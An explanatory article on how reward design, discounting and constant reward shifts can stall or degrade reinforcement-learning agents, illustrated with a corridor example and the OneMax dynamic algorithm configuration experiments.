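# How a reward function can stop a reinforcement-learning agent from improving

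## How rewards change a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number, the reward, after each action. It learns only from these rewards and has no worked examples of good behaviour, so a badly chosen reward function (the rule that turns events in the environment into rewards) can leave it with poor behaviour that more training does not fix. In the OneMax experiments, a controlled case published in 2025, agents even got worse as training went on.

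### States, rewards and returns

At every step the agent is in some state s, which describes its situation, such as the position on a game board or the angles of a robot's joints. It takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy may always choose the same action in a given state, or it may give each action a probability, π(a | s).

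An action often pays off only much later, so algorithms judge it by the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on. Each reward shrinks by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the next three rewards are 2, 0 and 5, and all later rewards are 0. At γ = 0.9 the return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 5 = 6.05. At γ = 0.5 the same rewards give 3.25, because the final 5 adds only 1.25.

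Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) also interprets it as an assumption about survival: at every step, the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ. Under that assumption, the interaction would last about 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This is the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead the agent takes rewards into account. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but progressively less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% of its face value, and one thirty steps away for about 4%.

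Rewards also differ in how often they give the agent information. A sparse reward has the same value, usually zero, for nearly everything the agent does, such as a point given only for winning a long game. A dense reward varies from step to step, for instance with how closely the current state resembles the goal. Sparse rewards are easy to specify correctly because the designer only has to recognise success. Dense rewards give the agent more to learn from, but the designer has to define progress, which is easier to get wrong.

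### Two routes from reward to policy

Algorithms that learn without a model of the environment fall into two broad families. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes value-based methods as defining the policy implicitly, through estimates of value, and policy optimisation as representing the policy explicitly and adjusting it directly. A reward changes the policy differently in each family.

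Q-learning is the standard value-based method. For every state and action it stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent would get by taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate η scales the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the two estimates are equal, the update leaves the old one unchanged.

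Murphy works through an example with three cells in a row, a goal worth 1 just past the last cell, γ = 0.9, and all estimates starting at zero. In the first episode (one attempt at the task, from start to finish), the agent wanders until it happens to reach the goal, and only the estimate for the final move changes, from 0 to 1. In the second episode, the middle cell's estimate rises to 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third, the first cell's rises to 0.81. In simple Q-learning, the effect of a reward therefore spreads backwards about one state per episode, and every correction is exactly zero until the first reward arrives.

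The policy then takes the action with the highest Q in each state. An agent that always did this would never learn about the alternatives, so most implementations add ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. When the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning provably finds the best policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate decays properly. The first condition matters because an untried action in a table keeps its initial estimate, however good the action is.

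For large problems, a neural network called a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table. In a double deep Q-network (DDQN), the current network selects the best next action and an older copy of it estimates that action's value. This reduces the overestimation that comes from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates. The policy depends only on the order of the values, and overestimation can change that order because in practice it raises some values more than others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) trained both versions on Atari games and found that, where DQN's overestimates were extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimates began. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes DDQN as only partially mitigating the bias.

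Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values as a way of choosing and change the action probabilities themselves. They rely on the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q here assumes that the agent follows its current policy after the action, and V(s) is the average return of that policy from state s. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. If θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, the basic update is

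θ ← θ + η A(s, a) ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

The last factor is the direction in which the parameters must move to make action a more likely. The parameters move in proportion to the advantage, so an action that did better than usual becomes more probable and one that did worse becomes less probable. If all the actions in a state do equally well, their true advantages are zero and the probabilities do not change on average.

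Two features of this update can contribute to stalled runs. It moves the policy toward a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves, even though a much better one may exist. It also learns from data collected by the policy it is adjusting, so as an action's probability falls, the agent samples it less and has fewer chances to find evidence in its favour. To counter this, some implementations add a bonus for keeping the policy random.

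Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far the policy moves in one round of updates. Once an action's probability has shifted in the favoured direction by more than a set fraction, often 20%, shifting it further no longer improves the training objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with a 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit or penalty, because on one of the tasks training without them left the agent far worse than the random policy it started from. Both versions used the same rewards, so an agent can get worse even when the reward function is adequate, and a falling score alone does not show that the reward is at fault.

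### What training maximises and what the designer wants

Both approaches adjust the policy to increase the training objective, which is usually the discounted sum of the rewards used in training. Task performance is what the designer cares about and measures separately, such as success rate or running time. The two often differ even in routine work. For example, Schulman and colleagues trained on discounted estimates but scored their robotics runs by the undiscounted total reward of the last 100 episodes.

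The choice of performance measure also affects how well an algorithm appears to perform. On 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 when measured by average reward over all of training. When only the last 100 episodes counted, it won 19 and another algorithm, ACER, won 28. A report that an agent stopped improving is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure used.

A run stagnates when further training fails to maintain or improve the policy. Stagnation usually appears as a flat line on a plot of task performance, and at least three different situations produce one.

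### One corridor, three causes

In this example, an agent starts in a corridor one cell wide, 2 steps from the left end and 20 steps from the right end. Its only actions are "left" and "right". The designer wants it to reach a door at the right end, which gives a reward of 1. In some versions, a coin at the left end gives a smaller reward. An episode ends when the agent reaches the door or the coin, or after 20 steps. Task performance is the share of episodes that end at the door.

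Only two policies need comparing, always walking left and always walking right. The door's reward arrives on the twentieth step, so it is discounted 19 times and, at γ = 0.9, contributes 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.135 to the return. The coin's reward arrives on the second step, so it is discounted only once.

| What goes wrong | Coin | γ | Return from walking left | Return from walking right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
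| No usable signal | none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.135 |
| Signal toward an inferior policy | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.135 |
| Poor policy scores best | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.014 |

Without the coin, the best policy under the reward function is the one the designer wants, but an agent that moves at random rarely reaches the door. It has to go right twenty times in a row, which happens about once in a million episodes. In every other episode, all rewards are zero. Q-learning that starts with estimates of zero then computes an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and leaves the estimates unchanged. A policy-gradient method multiplies its update by an advantage of zero, so the policy doesn't change either. Extra rewards for steps toward the door, known as reward shaping, would give the agent something to learn from, but such additions can also change which policy is best.

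Suppose the left end of the corridor also has a coin worth 0.1. Walking right still scores higher, 0.135 against 0.090, but a randomly moving agent picks up the coin in about two episodes out of three and still reaches the door in only one in a million. Q-learning soon has positive estimates for "left" around the starting cell and none for the door. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent goes right only 5% of the time wherever "left" has the higher estimate. If that holds throughout the corridor, the chance of reaching the door in an episode is around 10⁻²⁶. This failure to try the actions that would reveal the better policy is called under-exploration.

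A policy gradient with perfect information also pushes the agent in this direction, so the result doesn't depend on noise or bad luck. If the agent keeps moving at random afterwards, the exact value of a first step left rounds to 0.062 and that of a first step right to 0.024. The advantage of left is therefore about +0.019 and that of right about −0.019. Left is the better next step given how the agent currently behaves afterwards, but favoring it moves the agent away from the policy that scores higher.

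Finally, lowering γ to 0.8 with the coin still in place cuts the effective horizon from 10 steps to 5. The door is still worth ten times as much as the coin at face value, but from the starting cell it now contributes 0.014 and the coin 0.080, so walking left is the best policy under the training objective. An agent that had tried every action in every cell a thousand times would still walk left. The best policy switches from the door to the coin when γ falls below about 0.88. A larger coin has the same effect at the original γ of 0.9, where a coin worth 0.2 contributes 0.18 and the door 0.135. Murphy discusses misspecified rewards, where the agent maximises the reward but the result is not what the user wanted, separately from sparse rewards, which may be correct but still hard to optimise. In the corridor, the discount factor can produce the same mismatch between reward and intention even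 when the rewards look sensible.

In all three versions, the share of episodes that end at the door stays at or near zero. The training return stays at zero without the coin, but with the coin it climbs and levels off, as it would in a successful run. A plot of the return therefore doesn't show whether the agent missed a better policy or found the best one available. To find out, the designer has to compute the return of a policy known to do the task well, here the straight walk to the door, under the same rewards and the same γ. If that return is higher than the learned policy's, better exploration or some recorded walks to the door could help the agent learn the task. If it is lower, these methods would at best teach the agent more precisely that the coin yields a higher return, and the designer has to change the rewards or the discount factor.

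## Agents that got worse with training: the OneMax experiments

In February 2025, researchers reported that their agents finished training with worse policies than the agents had found early on. Mathematicians already knew a good policy for the task, so the researchers could measure how far each agent fell short. The first experiments used DDQN, and an extended version of the paper in December 2025 added PPO and more attempted fixes.

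The agents had to adjust a setting of another program while it ran, a problem called dynamic algorithm configuration. The program was a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely based on evolution, applied to a puzzle called OneMax.

### The puzzle and the genetic algorithm

In OneMax, a solver has to find a secret string of n bits. It can evaluate any string to get its fitness f, the number of positions that match the secret. If the secret is 10110, the string 10011 has a fitness of 3. *Using Automated Algorithm Configuration for Parameter Control* (Chen and Doerr, 2023) compares the puzzle to Mastermind with two colours and proposes the task that the agents later had to learn.

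The puzzle is easy, since flipping one bit at a time and keeping every improvement solves it in at most n + 1 evaluations. Researchers use it because they can work out mathematically how evolutionary algorithms behave on it.

The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm keeps one current string, x, and tries to improve it. It starts from a random string, which is usually about half right, and then repeats four steps:

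1. **Setting.** Choose a value for λ, which controls how many new strings the algorithm makes in this round.
2. **Mutation.** Draw a random number ℓ, usually close to λ. Make λ copies of x, flip ℓ randomly chosen bits in each, and evaluate them all. Call the best copy x′.
3. **Crossover.** Make λ more strings by mixing x and x′. Each bit comes from x′ with probability 1/λ and from x otherwise. Evaluate the strings that differ from both x and x′.
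4. **Selection.** Replace x with the best new string if that string is at least as good.

Late in a run, most bits are already correct, so flipping several usually breaks more than it fixes and makes x′ worse than x. *Multi-parameter Control for the (1+(λ,λ))-GA on OneMax* (Nguyen, Doerr and Le, 2025) describes crossover as a repair step that can keep a useful change from x′ and undo the harmful ones.

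Suppose n = 100 and one bit is still wrong. With λ = 1, the algorithm makes a single copy per round, and that copy must flip only the wrong bit, which happens in about 0.6% of rounds. Crossover reproduces x′, so each round takes one evaluation, and fixing the last bit takes about 171 evaluations on average.

With λ = 8, each copy has about eight flipped bits, and the chance that at least one of the eight copies has flipped the one bit that is still wrong is nearly even. Such a copy has also flipped about seven correct bits, but it still scores higher than the other copies, so it becomes x′. Each crossover string then takes about one change from x′. The chance that at least one of these strings takes only the useful change is about one in three. Averaged over the possible values of ℓ, a round succeeds about 15% of the time and uses about 13 evaluations. The last bit therefore takes about 87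 evaluations, roughly half as many as with λ = 1.

Early in a run, small values are better. When half the bits are wrong, a single flip helps half the time, and extra copies mostly waste evaluations. A good policy therefore raises λ as the fitness rises. Earlier theoretical work gave a formula for this:

λ = √(n / (n − f))

At n = 100, the formula sets λ to 1.4 when half the bits are right and to 10 when one is wrong. With λ chosen this way, the average number of evaluations grows only in proportion to n, which no fixed value of λ can achieve.

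### A task with a known good policy

The agent chooses λ. Its state is the fitness of the current string, and its actions are the powers of two up to n, so at n = 100 it can choose 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. One step is one round of the genetic algorithm. An episode ends when the algorithm finds the secret string or reaches a cutoff of 0.8n² evaluations, which is 8,000 at n = 100. Task performance is the runtime, the average number of evaluations the algorithm needs, so lower is better.

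As a baseline, the researchers rounded the formula to the nearest allowed value. At n = 100, this baseline sets λ to 1 up to a fitness of 55, 2 from 56 to 88, 4 from 89 to 97, and 8 for the last two bits. It takes 593 evaluations, compared with 583 for the exact formula, so the limited choice of actions cannot explain an agent's much longer runtime.

Chen and Doerr also computed nearly optimal policies. The genetic algorithm never accepts a worse string, so they could use dynamic programming, which finds the best λ for the last bit first and then works backwards through the lower fitness values. At n = 100, the nearly optimal policy takes 531 evaluations.

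When a training curve went flat, the researchers therefore knew that a better policy existed, and roughly how good it was.

Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself and would remain under any reward function. Chen and Doerr found that small changes in λ can change the runtime abruptly. They also tried irace, a general algorithm-tuning tool that does not use reinforcement learning. When irace set a separate λ for every fitness value, its policies were much slower than the formula, especially from n = 200 upwards. Its policies were faster than the formula only after Chen and Doerr grouped the fitness values into a few bins and tuned these in stages.

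### The reward and the training runs

The reward for each round was the gain in fitness minus the number of evaluations:

r = Δf − E

A round that fixes one bit with 13 evaluations earns 1 − 13 = −12. A failed round with λ = 1 earns −1.

This reward looks sensible because, over a complete run, the fitness gains add up to n minus the starting fitness, whichever values of λ the agent chooses. Without discounting, the agent's choices therefore affect the total reward only through the number of evaluations, and the policy with the highest total is also the fastest. Among runs that reach the cutoff, the Δf term gives a higher total to those that came closer to the secret string.

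The researchers also tested a scaled version of the reward, (Δf − E)/n. A round costs up to about 2λ evaluations, and larger problems allow larger values of λ, so the range of rewards widens with problem size. At n = 300, the agent can choose λ = 256, and a single round can cost several hundred evaluations. Dividing every reward by n leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but gives the neural network smaller numbers to fit.

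For each reward and each of four problem sizes, the researchers trained DDQN 10 times for 500,000 steps. They set γ to 0.99 and ε to 0.2, and filled the agent's memory with 10,000 random steps before learning began. Every 2,000 steps they tested the current policy on 100 runs of the genetic algorithm, which gave 250 checkpoints per training run. Afterwards they retested the five best checkpoints on 1,000 runs each and kept the best one.

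### Early success and later decline

The table gives runtimes in evaluations. The rows for DDQN and PPO show the best policies found at any point in training, which may be much better than the policies the agents ended with. The last row gives the calculated runtime of a policy that never raises λ.

| Policy | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly optimal | 246 | 531 | 1,122 | 1,725 |
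| Baseline (rounded formula) | 274 | 593 | 1,249 | 1,889 |
| DDQN, scaled reward | 255 | 584 | 1,364 | 2,078 |
| DDQN, original reward | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| PPO, scaled reward | 276 | 640 | 1,481 | 2,412 |
| PPO, original reward | 277 | 667 | 1,561 | 2,559 |
| Always λ = 1 | about 280 | about 680 | about 1,600 | about 2,600 |

With the original reward, DDQN matched the baseline at n = 50 but was 32% slower at n = 300, where its best policy was only about 4% faster than never raising λ. Scaling the reward helped at every size, and at n = 100 it produced a policy slightly faster than the baseline.

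That policy came from early in training. In an example run with the original reward at n = 100, DDQN also found a good policy near the start, but its later policies were slower and stayed slow until the end. The average runtime rose late in training in the other runs too. As performance declined, the agents chose λ = 1, the smallest value available, in nearly every state. PPO improved for about 40,000 steps at n = 100, then stalled without finding a good policy.

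To measure the decline, the researchers counted the checkpoints whose runtime was within a quarter of a standard deviation of the baseline's, which at n = 100 means about 561 to 625 evaluations. With the scaled reward, 29% of all checkpoints met this standard, compared with 18% in the second half of training and 9% in the last quarter. That works out to about 40% in the first half and 27% in the third quarter. Someone who kept the last policy would probably have had a poor one, even though the same run had produced many good ones.

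With the original reward, the share at n = 100 was only 0.05 over the whole of training, and it also fell over time. At n = 200 and n = 300 it was zero with both rewards. At n = 50 it was 1 throughout, but this is weak evidence of learning because runtimes from about 255 to 293 count as close to the baseline at that size, and an agent that always chose λ = 1 would also have been in that range.

The results for n = 300 differ between the two versions of the study. For the scaled reward, the February version gives 2,077.52 evaluations, or about 6.93 per bit, and the December version gives 6.165 per bit, which would make DDQN faster than the baseline's 6.298. The figures for the original reward also differ, at 8.33 per bit in February and 8.615 in December, while those for the three smaller sizes agree. A policy at 6.165 would count as close to the baseline, yet the December version gives the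 share of such policies at n = 300 as zero. A few successes among 2,500 checkpoints could round to zero, but the table uses the February figure because it fits the other results better.

### Counting how much the policy changes

The researchers next looked at how the policy changed during training. They counted the states in which the chosen action differed between two consecutive checkpoints:

D(πₜ, πₜ₋₁) = Σₛ 1[πₜ(s) ≠ πₜ₋₁(s)]

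The term in the sum is 1 if the two policies choose different actions in state s and 0 if they choose the same one. For example, an agent might make these choices of λ in the last five states at n = 100:

| Checkpoint | f = 95 | f = 96 | f = 97 | f = 98 | f = 99 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | – |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
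| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Between the first and second checkpoints, the choice changes at f = 96 and f = 99, so D = 2. The drop from 8 to 1 counts the same as the drop from 4 to 2. At the fourth checkpoint D is 0 because the agent has settled on λ = 1, but it would also be 0 if the agent had settled on the good policy in the first row.

The researchers expected D to start high in a healthy run, while the agent tried different policies, and to fall as it settled on a good one. For DDQN at n = 100, D stayed close to zero from the start with the original reward. With the scaled reward, D started high and then fell, as in a healthy run, but the agent still got worse. For PPO, D fell quickly with the original reward, so the agent settled too soon. With the scaled reward, D stayed high throughout and the agent never settled.

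A policy can change in an important way even when D is low. In a version of the task where the agent controls four settings, Nguyen and colleagues found that the learned policies kept the λ for mutation at 1 until about 95% of the bits were right. If good policies for the simpler task are similar, an agent could lose a good policy by changing its choice in only a few of the 100 states.

### The diagnosis and the cures that failed

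The researchers suggested that under-exploration had trapped the agent in poor policies, and they named the pattern "divergence-stagnation". Divergence here means that the runtime moves away from the baseline. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the word often means that a network's values grow without limit.)

The reward gives the agent an immediate reason to prefer small values of λ. A round with λ = 1 uses one evaluation, while a round with λ = 64 uses about 100, and late in a run either one usually gains at most one bit. The benefit of a larger λ comes only later, when the run finishes in fewer rounds.

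To test whether the agent was exploring too little, the researchers raised ε from 0.2 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at n = 100. Even with more random actions, the runtime still got worse during training. With the original reward, the share of checkpoints close to the baseline never exceeded 0.1. The curves of D for the different values of ε were almost indistinguishable.

They tried three fixes for PPO. The first was the entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Larger bonuses produced more varied policies, and the smallest tested, a weight of 0.05, looked promising, but training was unstable and did not settle on a good policy.

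The second was to train for 2 million steps, four times as long as before. With large entropy bonuses, the runtime kept fluctuating. With the scaled reward and no bonus, PPO looked promising at first and then gradually declined to the same poor policy it had reached under the original reward.

The third was a week-long automated search that tested 43 combinations of seven PPO settings, including the learning rate, the entropy bonus and the discount factor. At n = 50 the best combination cut the runtime from 276 to 268 evaluations, but at n = 100 the runtime rose from 640 to 662, and it also rose at the two larger sizes. Training became steadier, but this was not much of an improvement, because the best policy at n = 100 was now within about 3% of always choosing λ = 1.

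PPO also did badly when the agent controlled four settings. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO's policies frequently collapsed, while DDQN avoided this with the help of a shifted reward and a discount factor closer to 1.

### Was exploration the problem?

The failure of larger ε casts doubt on the diagnosis. The researchers attributed it to uniformly random actions exploring poorly. This is often true, as it was in the corridor, but in OneMax every round brings a reward, and a single well-chosen λ can fix a bit immediately. With ε = 0.2 and seven actions, the agent also tries each value of λ at random in about 3% of its steps, or some 14,000 times in a training run. Many of these trials happen where they matter, since more than 64% of the baseline's rounds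 at n = 100 fall in the late stage, where λ has to rise quickly.

The discount factor is another possible explanation. When n = 100 and one bit is still wrong, always choosing λ = 8 finishes in half as many evaluations as always choosing λ = 1. But at γ = 0.99, the expected return is about −81 for λ = 8 and −63 for λ = 1, so the slower choice scores better. With λ = 1, each round uses only one evaluation, and discounting limits the total penalty to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, however long the run lasts. With λ = 8, each round uses about 13 evaluations, and most of the penalty comes early, when discounting has barely reduced it. Without discounting, λ = 8 has the better expected return, about −86 compared with −170 for λ = 1.

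More exploration in that state would only confirm that λ = 1 has the higher return. Dividing the rewards by n doesn't help either, because it shrinks both returns by the same factor. The December version of the study lists a short planning horizon as a second cause, alongside under-exploration.

This could also explain why DDQN got worse with training. Its value estimates are rough at first and may happen to favour a larger λ. As the estimates become more accurate, the policy would move toward the one with the highest discounted return, which in this state means λ = 1. The calculation covers only one state and two fixed choices, so it doesn't rule out poor exploration as another cause.

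## Discounting, constant offsets and scale

With one bit left, choosing λ = 1 gave a higher discounted return than choosing λ = 8, even though it was slower. If the same holds across the task, the OneMax agents were not stuck, because they had found the policy that maximized their training objective. They would need a different objective rather than more exploration, as in the corridor with the lower γ.

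### The last missing bit

At n = 100, with 99 bits right, a round costs E evaluations on average and finishes the puzzle with probability p. If it fails, the agent faces the same position one step later. The expected discounted cost C is therefore E + γ(1 − p)C, which rearranges to

C = E / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The published studies do not include this calculation, but the steps of the genetic algorithm determine p and E for every λ. The figures leave out the reward of 1 for the final bit, so they differ by about 1 from the returns given earlier.

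| λ | p | E | Cost at γ = 1 | Cost at γ = 0.99 | Cost at γ = 0.99, rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0058 | 1 | 171 | 63 | 254 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 2.9 | 184 | 114 | 230 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 6.5 | 133 | 112 | 163 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 13.1 | 87 | 82 | 101 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 26.1 | 88 | 86 | 96 |

Without discounting, λ = 8 gives the highest return. At γ = 0.99, λ = 1 gives the highest return because its later evaluations barely count. The two switch order at a γ of about 0.994.

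Lowering every reward by 3 adds 3 to the penalty for each round. This penalizes λ = 1 the most because it needs so many rounds, and the ranking reverses again, to 254 against 101. The offset is slightly too large, since λ = 16 now ranks above λ = 8 despite using slightly more evaluations.

This covers only one state, and the argument for earlier states is rougher. If an agent always chooses λ = 1, its discounted total of evaluations is at most 100 from any state and still 63 from the last one. Jumping straight to the last state would therefore save it at most 37, while each round with λ = 8 uses 12 more evaluations than a round with λ = 1. The agent thus has little reason to hurry, though this doesn't prove that λ = 1 is best in every state.

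### Raising the discount factor

If discounting is the problem, a higher γ should fix it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) tested five values of γ in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, the December version of the OneMax study. They reasoned that γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 rounds, while the baseline policy takes about 67 rounds at n = 50 and 150 at n = 100. The last-state figures suggest that the length of the slow policy's run matters even more than the baseline's. Always choosing λ = 1 takes about 680 rounds at n = 100, and discounting gives most of them little weight in the return.

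The table shows DDQN's best runtime at n = 100, where the baseline takes 593 evaluations and the nearly optimal policy takes 531. The number in brackets is the area between the learning curve and the baseline, so a smaller number means the agent spent more of its training close to a good policy.

| γ | Original reward | Reward divided by n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 671 (4.39) | 671 (4.39) |
| 0.99 | 644 (4.32) | 584 (3.64) |
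| 0.995 | 586 (2.10) | 576 (1.83) |
| 0.9998 | 551 (0.92) | 540 (1.04) |
| 1 | 550 (0.99) | 540 (1.28) |

With the original reward, the runtime divided by n fell from 6.437 at γ = 0.99 to 5.499 at γ = 1. The largest drop between neighbouring values of γ came between 0.99 and 0.995. The switch from λ = 1 to λ = 8 also falls in this interval, according to the last-state calculation. At γ = 0.9, DDQN's best policy was barely faster than a policy that never raises λ.

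Removing the discount also largely stopped the agents from getting worse at n = 100. This held for both rewards, with no change to ε and no new exploration method. At n = 300, the runtime per bit fell from more than 8 to 6.03, which is better than the baseline's 6.30.

Learning was still fairly unstable at γ = 1. With 1.5 million training steps and the original reward, undiscounted DDQN beat the baseline at n = 500, roughly tied with it at n = 1,000 and lost on the largest puzzles, n = 2,000, where it needed 7.19 evaluations per bit against the baseline's 6.82. The training objective no longer favours the slow policy at γ = 1, so something else must limit learning at n = 2,000.

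### How a constant could encourage exploration

The researchers' other successful fix was a reward shift, which adds the same constant b to the reward at every step. They took it from *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022).

In a task that never ends, the agent receives the constant b at every future step, whatever it does. This adds b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ), to the value of every action. At γ = 0.99, a shift of −3 lowers every value by 300. The differences between action values don't change, so the best action stays the same.

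The learning process does change, because a neural network usually starts with estimates near zero. Once the true values have dropped by 300, those starting estimates are far too high. When the agent tries an action, the update lowers that action's estimate toward its true value, while untried actions keep their inflated estimates. An agent that picks the highest estimate then picks an untried action next. This is optimistic initialisation, an old way to encourage exploration, and a negative shift produces it without changing the network's starting weights.

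A positive shift has the opposite effect because it leaves the starting estimates too low. The first action the agent tries soon looks better than the rest, so the agent keeps choosing it. Sun and colleagues call this conservative exploitation. It can be useful when an agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot check whether an unfamiliar action is as good as it looks.

Optimism also takes effect earlier than a novelty bonus. An optimistic estimate attracts the agent to a new state before it has been there, whereas the agent receives a bonus only after reaching the state. One popular bonus, random network distillation, gives the agent extra reward for states that a small network predicts poorly. This bonus is always positive, so at the start of training it acts like a positive shift. In tests on the MountainCar control problem and four grid-navigation tasks, adding the bonus made DQN perform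 worse. When a constant was subtracted to make the bonus negative, DQN with the bonus performed better than plain DQN. A shift of −0.5 without any bonus also improved DQN.

The clearest case in their paper is a maze in which the only reward is +1 at the goal. With a negative shift, Q-learning found the goal much faster and beat a method that rewards rarely visited states. The shift also penalises long routes, but the discounted +1 already favoured the shortest one, so the best policy was the same with or without the shift. Better exploration is therefore the natural explanation for the faster learning.

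Sun and colleagues give no theoretical rule for choosing b. They suggest that a second learning system could adjust it during training, but in their experiments they used constants chosen by hand.

### Constant shifts on OneMax

The February version of *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) tried six fixed shifts with DDQN at γ = 0.99. The table gives runtimes, measured in evaluations.

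| Shift | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 282 | 679 | 1,578 | 2,564 |
| +3 | 283 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,584 |
| +1 | 283 | 681 | 1,579 | 2,581 |
| None | 271 | 644 | 1,409 | 2,500 |
| −1 | 250 | 568 | 1,315 | 2,112 |
| −3 | 252 | 542 | 1,195 | 1,944 |
| −5 | 250 | 552 | 1,134 | 1,835 |
| Adaptive, February | 250 | 542 | 1,179 | 1,830 |
| Adaptive, December | 246 | 544 | 1,145 | 1,797 |
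| Baseline | 274 | 593 | 1,249 | 1,889 |

Every negative shift helped at every size, and every positive shift hurt. The runtimes under positive shifts almost match those from always choosing λ = 1.

The negative shifts also kept the agents from losing their good policies. For sizes up to n = 200, around 90% or more of the checkpoints came close to the baseline with the best shift for each size. At n = 300 the share was about half as large, but it grew during training instead of shrinking. With a shift of −3 at n = 100, the policy changed much more between checkpoints than it had under the original reward, then gradually settled.

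The best constant depends on the size of the puzzle, so the researchers looked for a formula. They based it on the rewards from DDQN's random steps before training, which show how large a typical penalty is. In February they set b to −0.2 times the absolute value of the median reward. In December they replaced this with

b = 0.0052 × R̄ × Q₁/Q₃

where R̄ is the mean reward and Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles. R̄ is negative, so b is negative too. The researchers added the quartile ratio because the spread of rewards grows quickly with n, and they picked the factor 0.0052 by comparing the results with the best fixed shifts at n = 100.

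With the December formula, DDQN beat the baseline at all seven sizes tested, up to n = 2,000. At the three largest sizes, it first beat the baseline after 30,000 to 34,000 training steps, while undiscounted DDQN with the original reward needed between 108,000 and 476,000. However, the formula comes from fitting OneMax results, and the February paper warns that its own factor of 0.2 may need retuning on a new task.

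### When episodes end, the constant changes the goal

The proof that a shift is harmless assumes that the constant keeps arriving forever, but OneMax episodes end. If T rounds remain, the shift adds only

b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

and the agent's choices affect T. A negative constant then acts as a fee for every round, and a positive one pays the agent to take longer. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, make the same objection in general terms. They restrict offsets to tasks without episodes because in episodic tasks an offset "changes the underlying problem".

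In the last state of OneMax, the shift of −3 adds about 190 to the cost of λ = 1 and 19 to the cost of λ = 8, which makes λ = 8 the cheaper choice. A harmless shift would add 300 to both, giving 363 for λ = 1 and 382 for λ = 8, and λ = 1 would still win.

Positive shifts have the opposite effect. A round with λ = 1 uses one evaluation, so a shift of +3 changes the reward for an unsuccessful round from −1 to +2. An agent with one bit still wrong can now collect more reward by prolonging the run with unsuccessful rounds than by finishing. Over a whole run without discounting, always choosing λ = 1 would gain about 2,040 from the shift and lose about 680 for evaluations, while the baseline would gain about 450 and lose 593. An agent trained on this reward should therefore choose λ = 1 even after perfect exploration, and the runtimes under positive shifts suggest that the agents did.

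In its supplement, the December paper defends the shift as potential-based shaping with the same potential in every state. That argument doesn't cover the end of an episode, where the potential has to be zero.

The same problem can make a negative shift harmful. In the corridor example, with a coin worth 0.1 and γ = 0.9, walking to the door returned 0.135 and walking to the coin 0.090. A shift of just −0.01 lowers the door's return to about 0.047 and the coin's to 0.071. The agent might explore more, but the coin would now be the better choice under the shifted rewards. The shift in OneMax avoided this problem because the designer happened to want shorter runs too.

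Some of the evidence for the optimism theory also has this weakness. Sun and colleagues usually added 8 to every reward in their tests on fixed datasets, and this improved the learned policies for simulated hopping and walking robots. Episodes in the standard versions of these tasks end when the robot falls, so the constant also rewards the robot for staying upright. The improvement could come from more cautious value estimates, from this extra incentive, or from both.

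### Which explanation fits the OneMax results?

For DDQN at n = 100, the discounted objective explains more of the evidence than poor exploration does. It accounts for the agents' preference for λ = 1, their drift toward that choice after finding better policies, and the failure of extra random actions to help. Poor exploration would not explain the drift, because an agent that had never discovered the benefits of a larger λ would have no better policy to lose. The discounted objective also predicts roughly which values of γ should improve the results.

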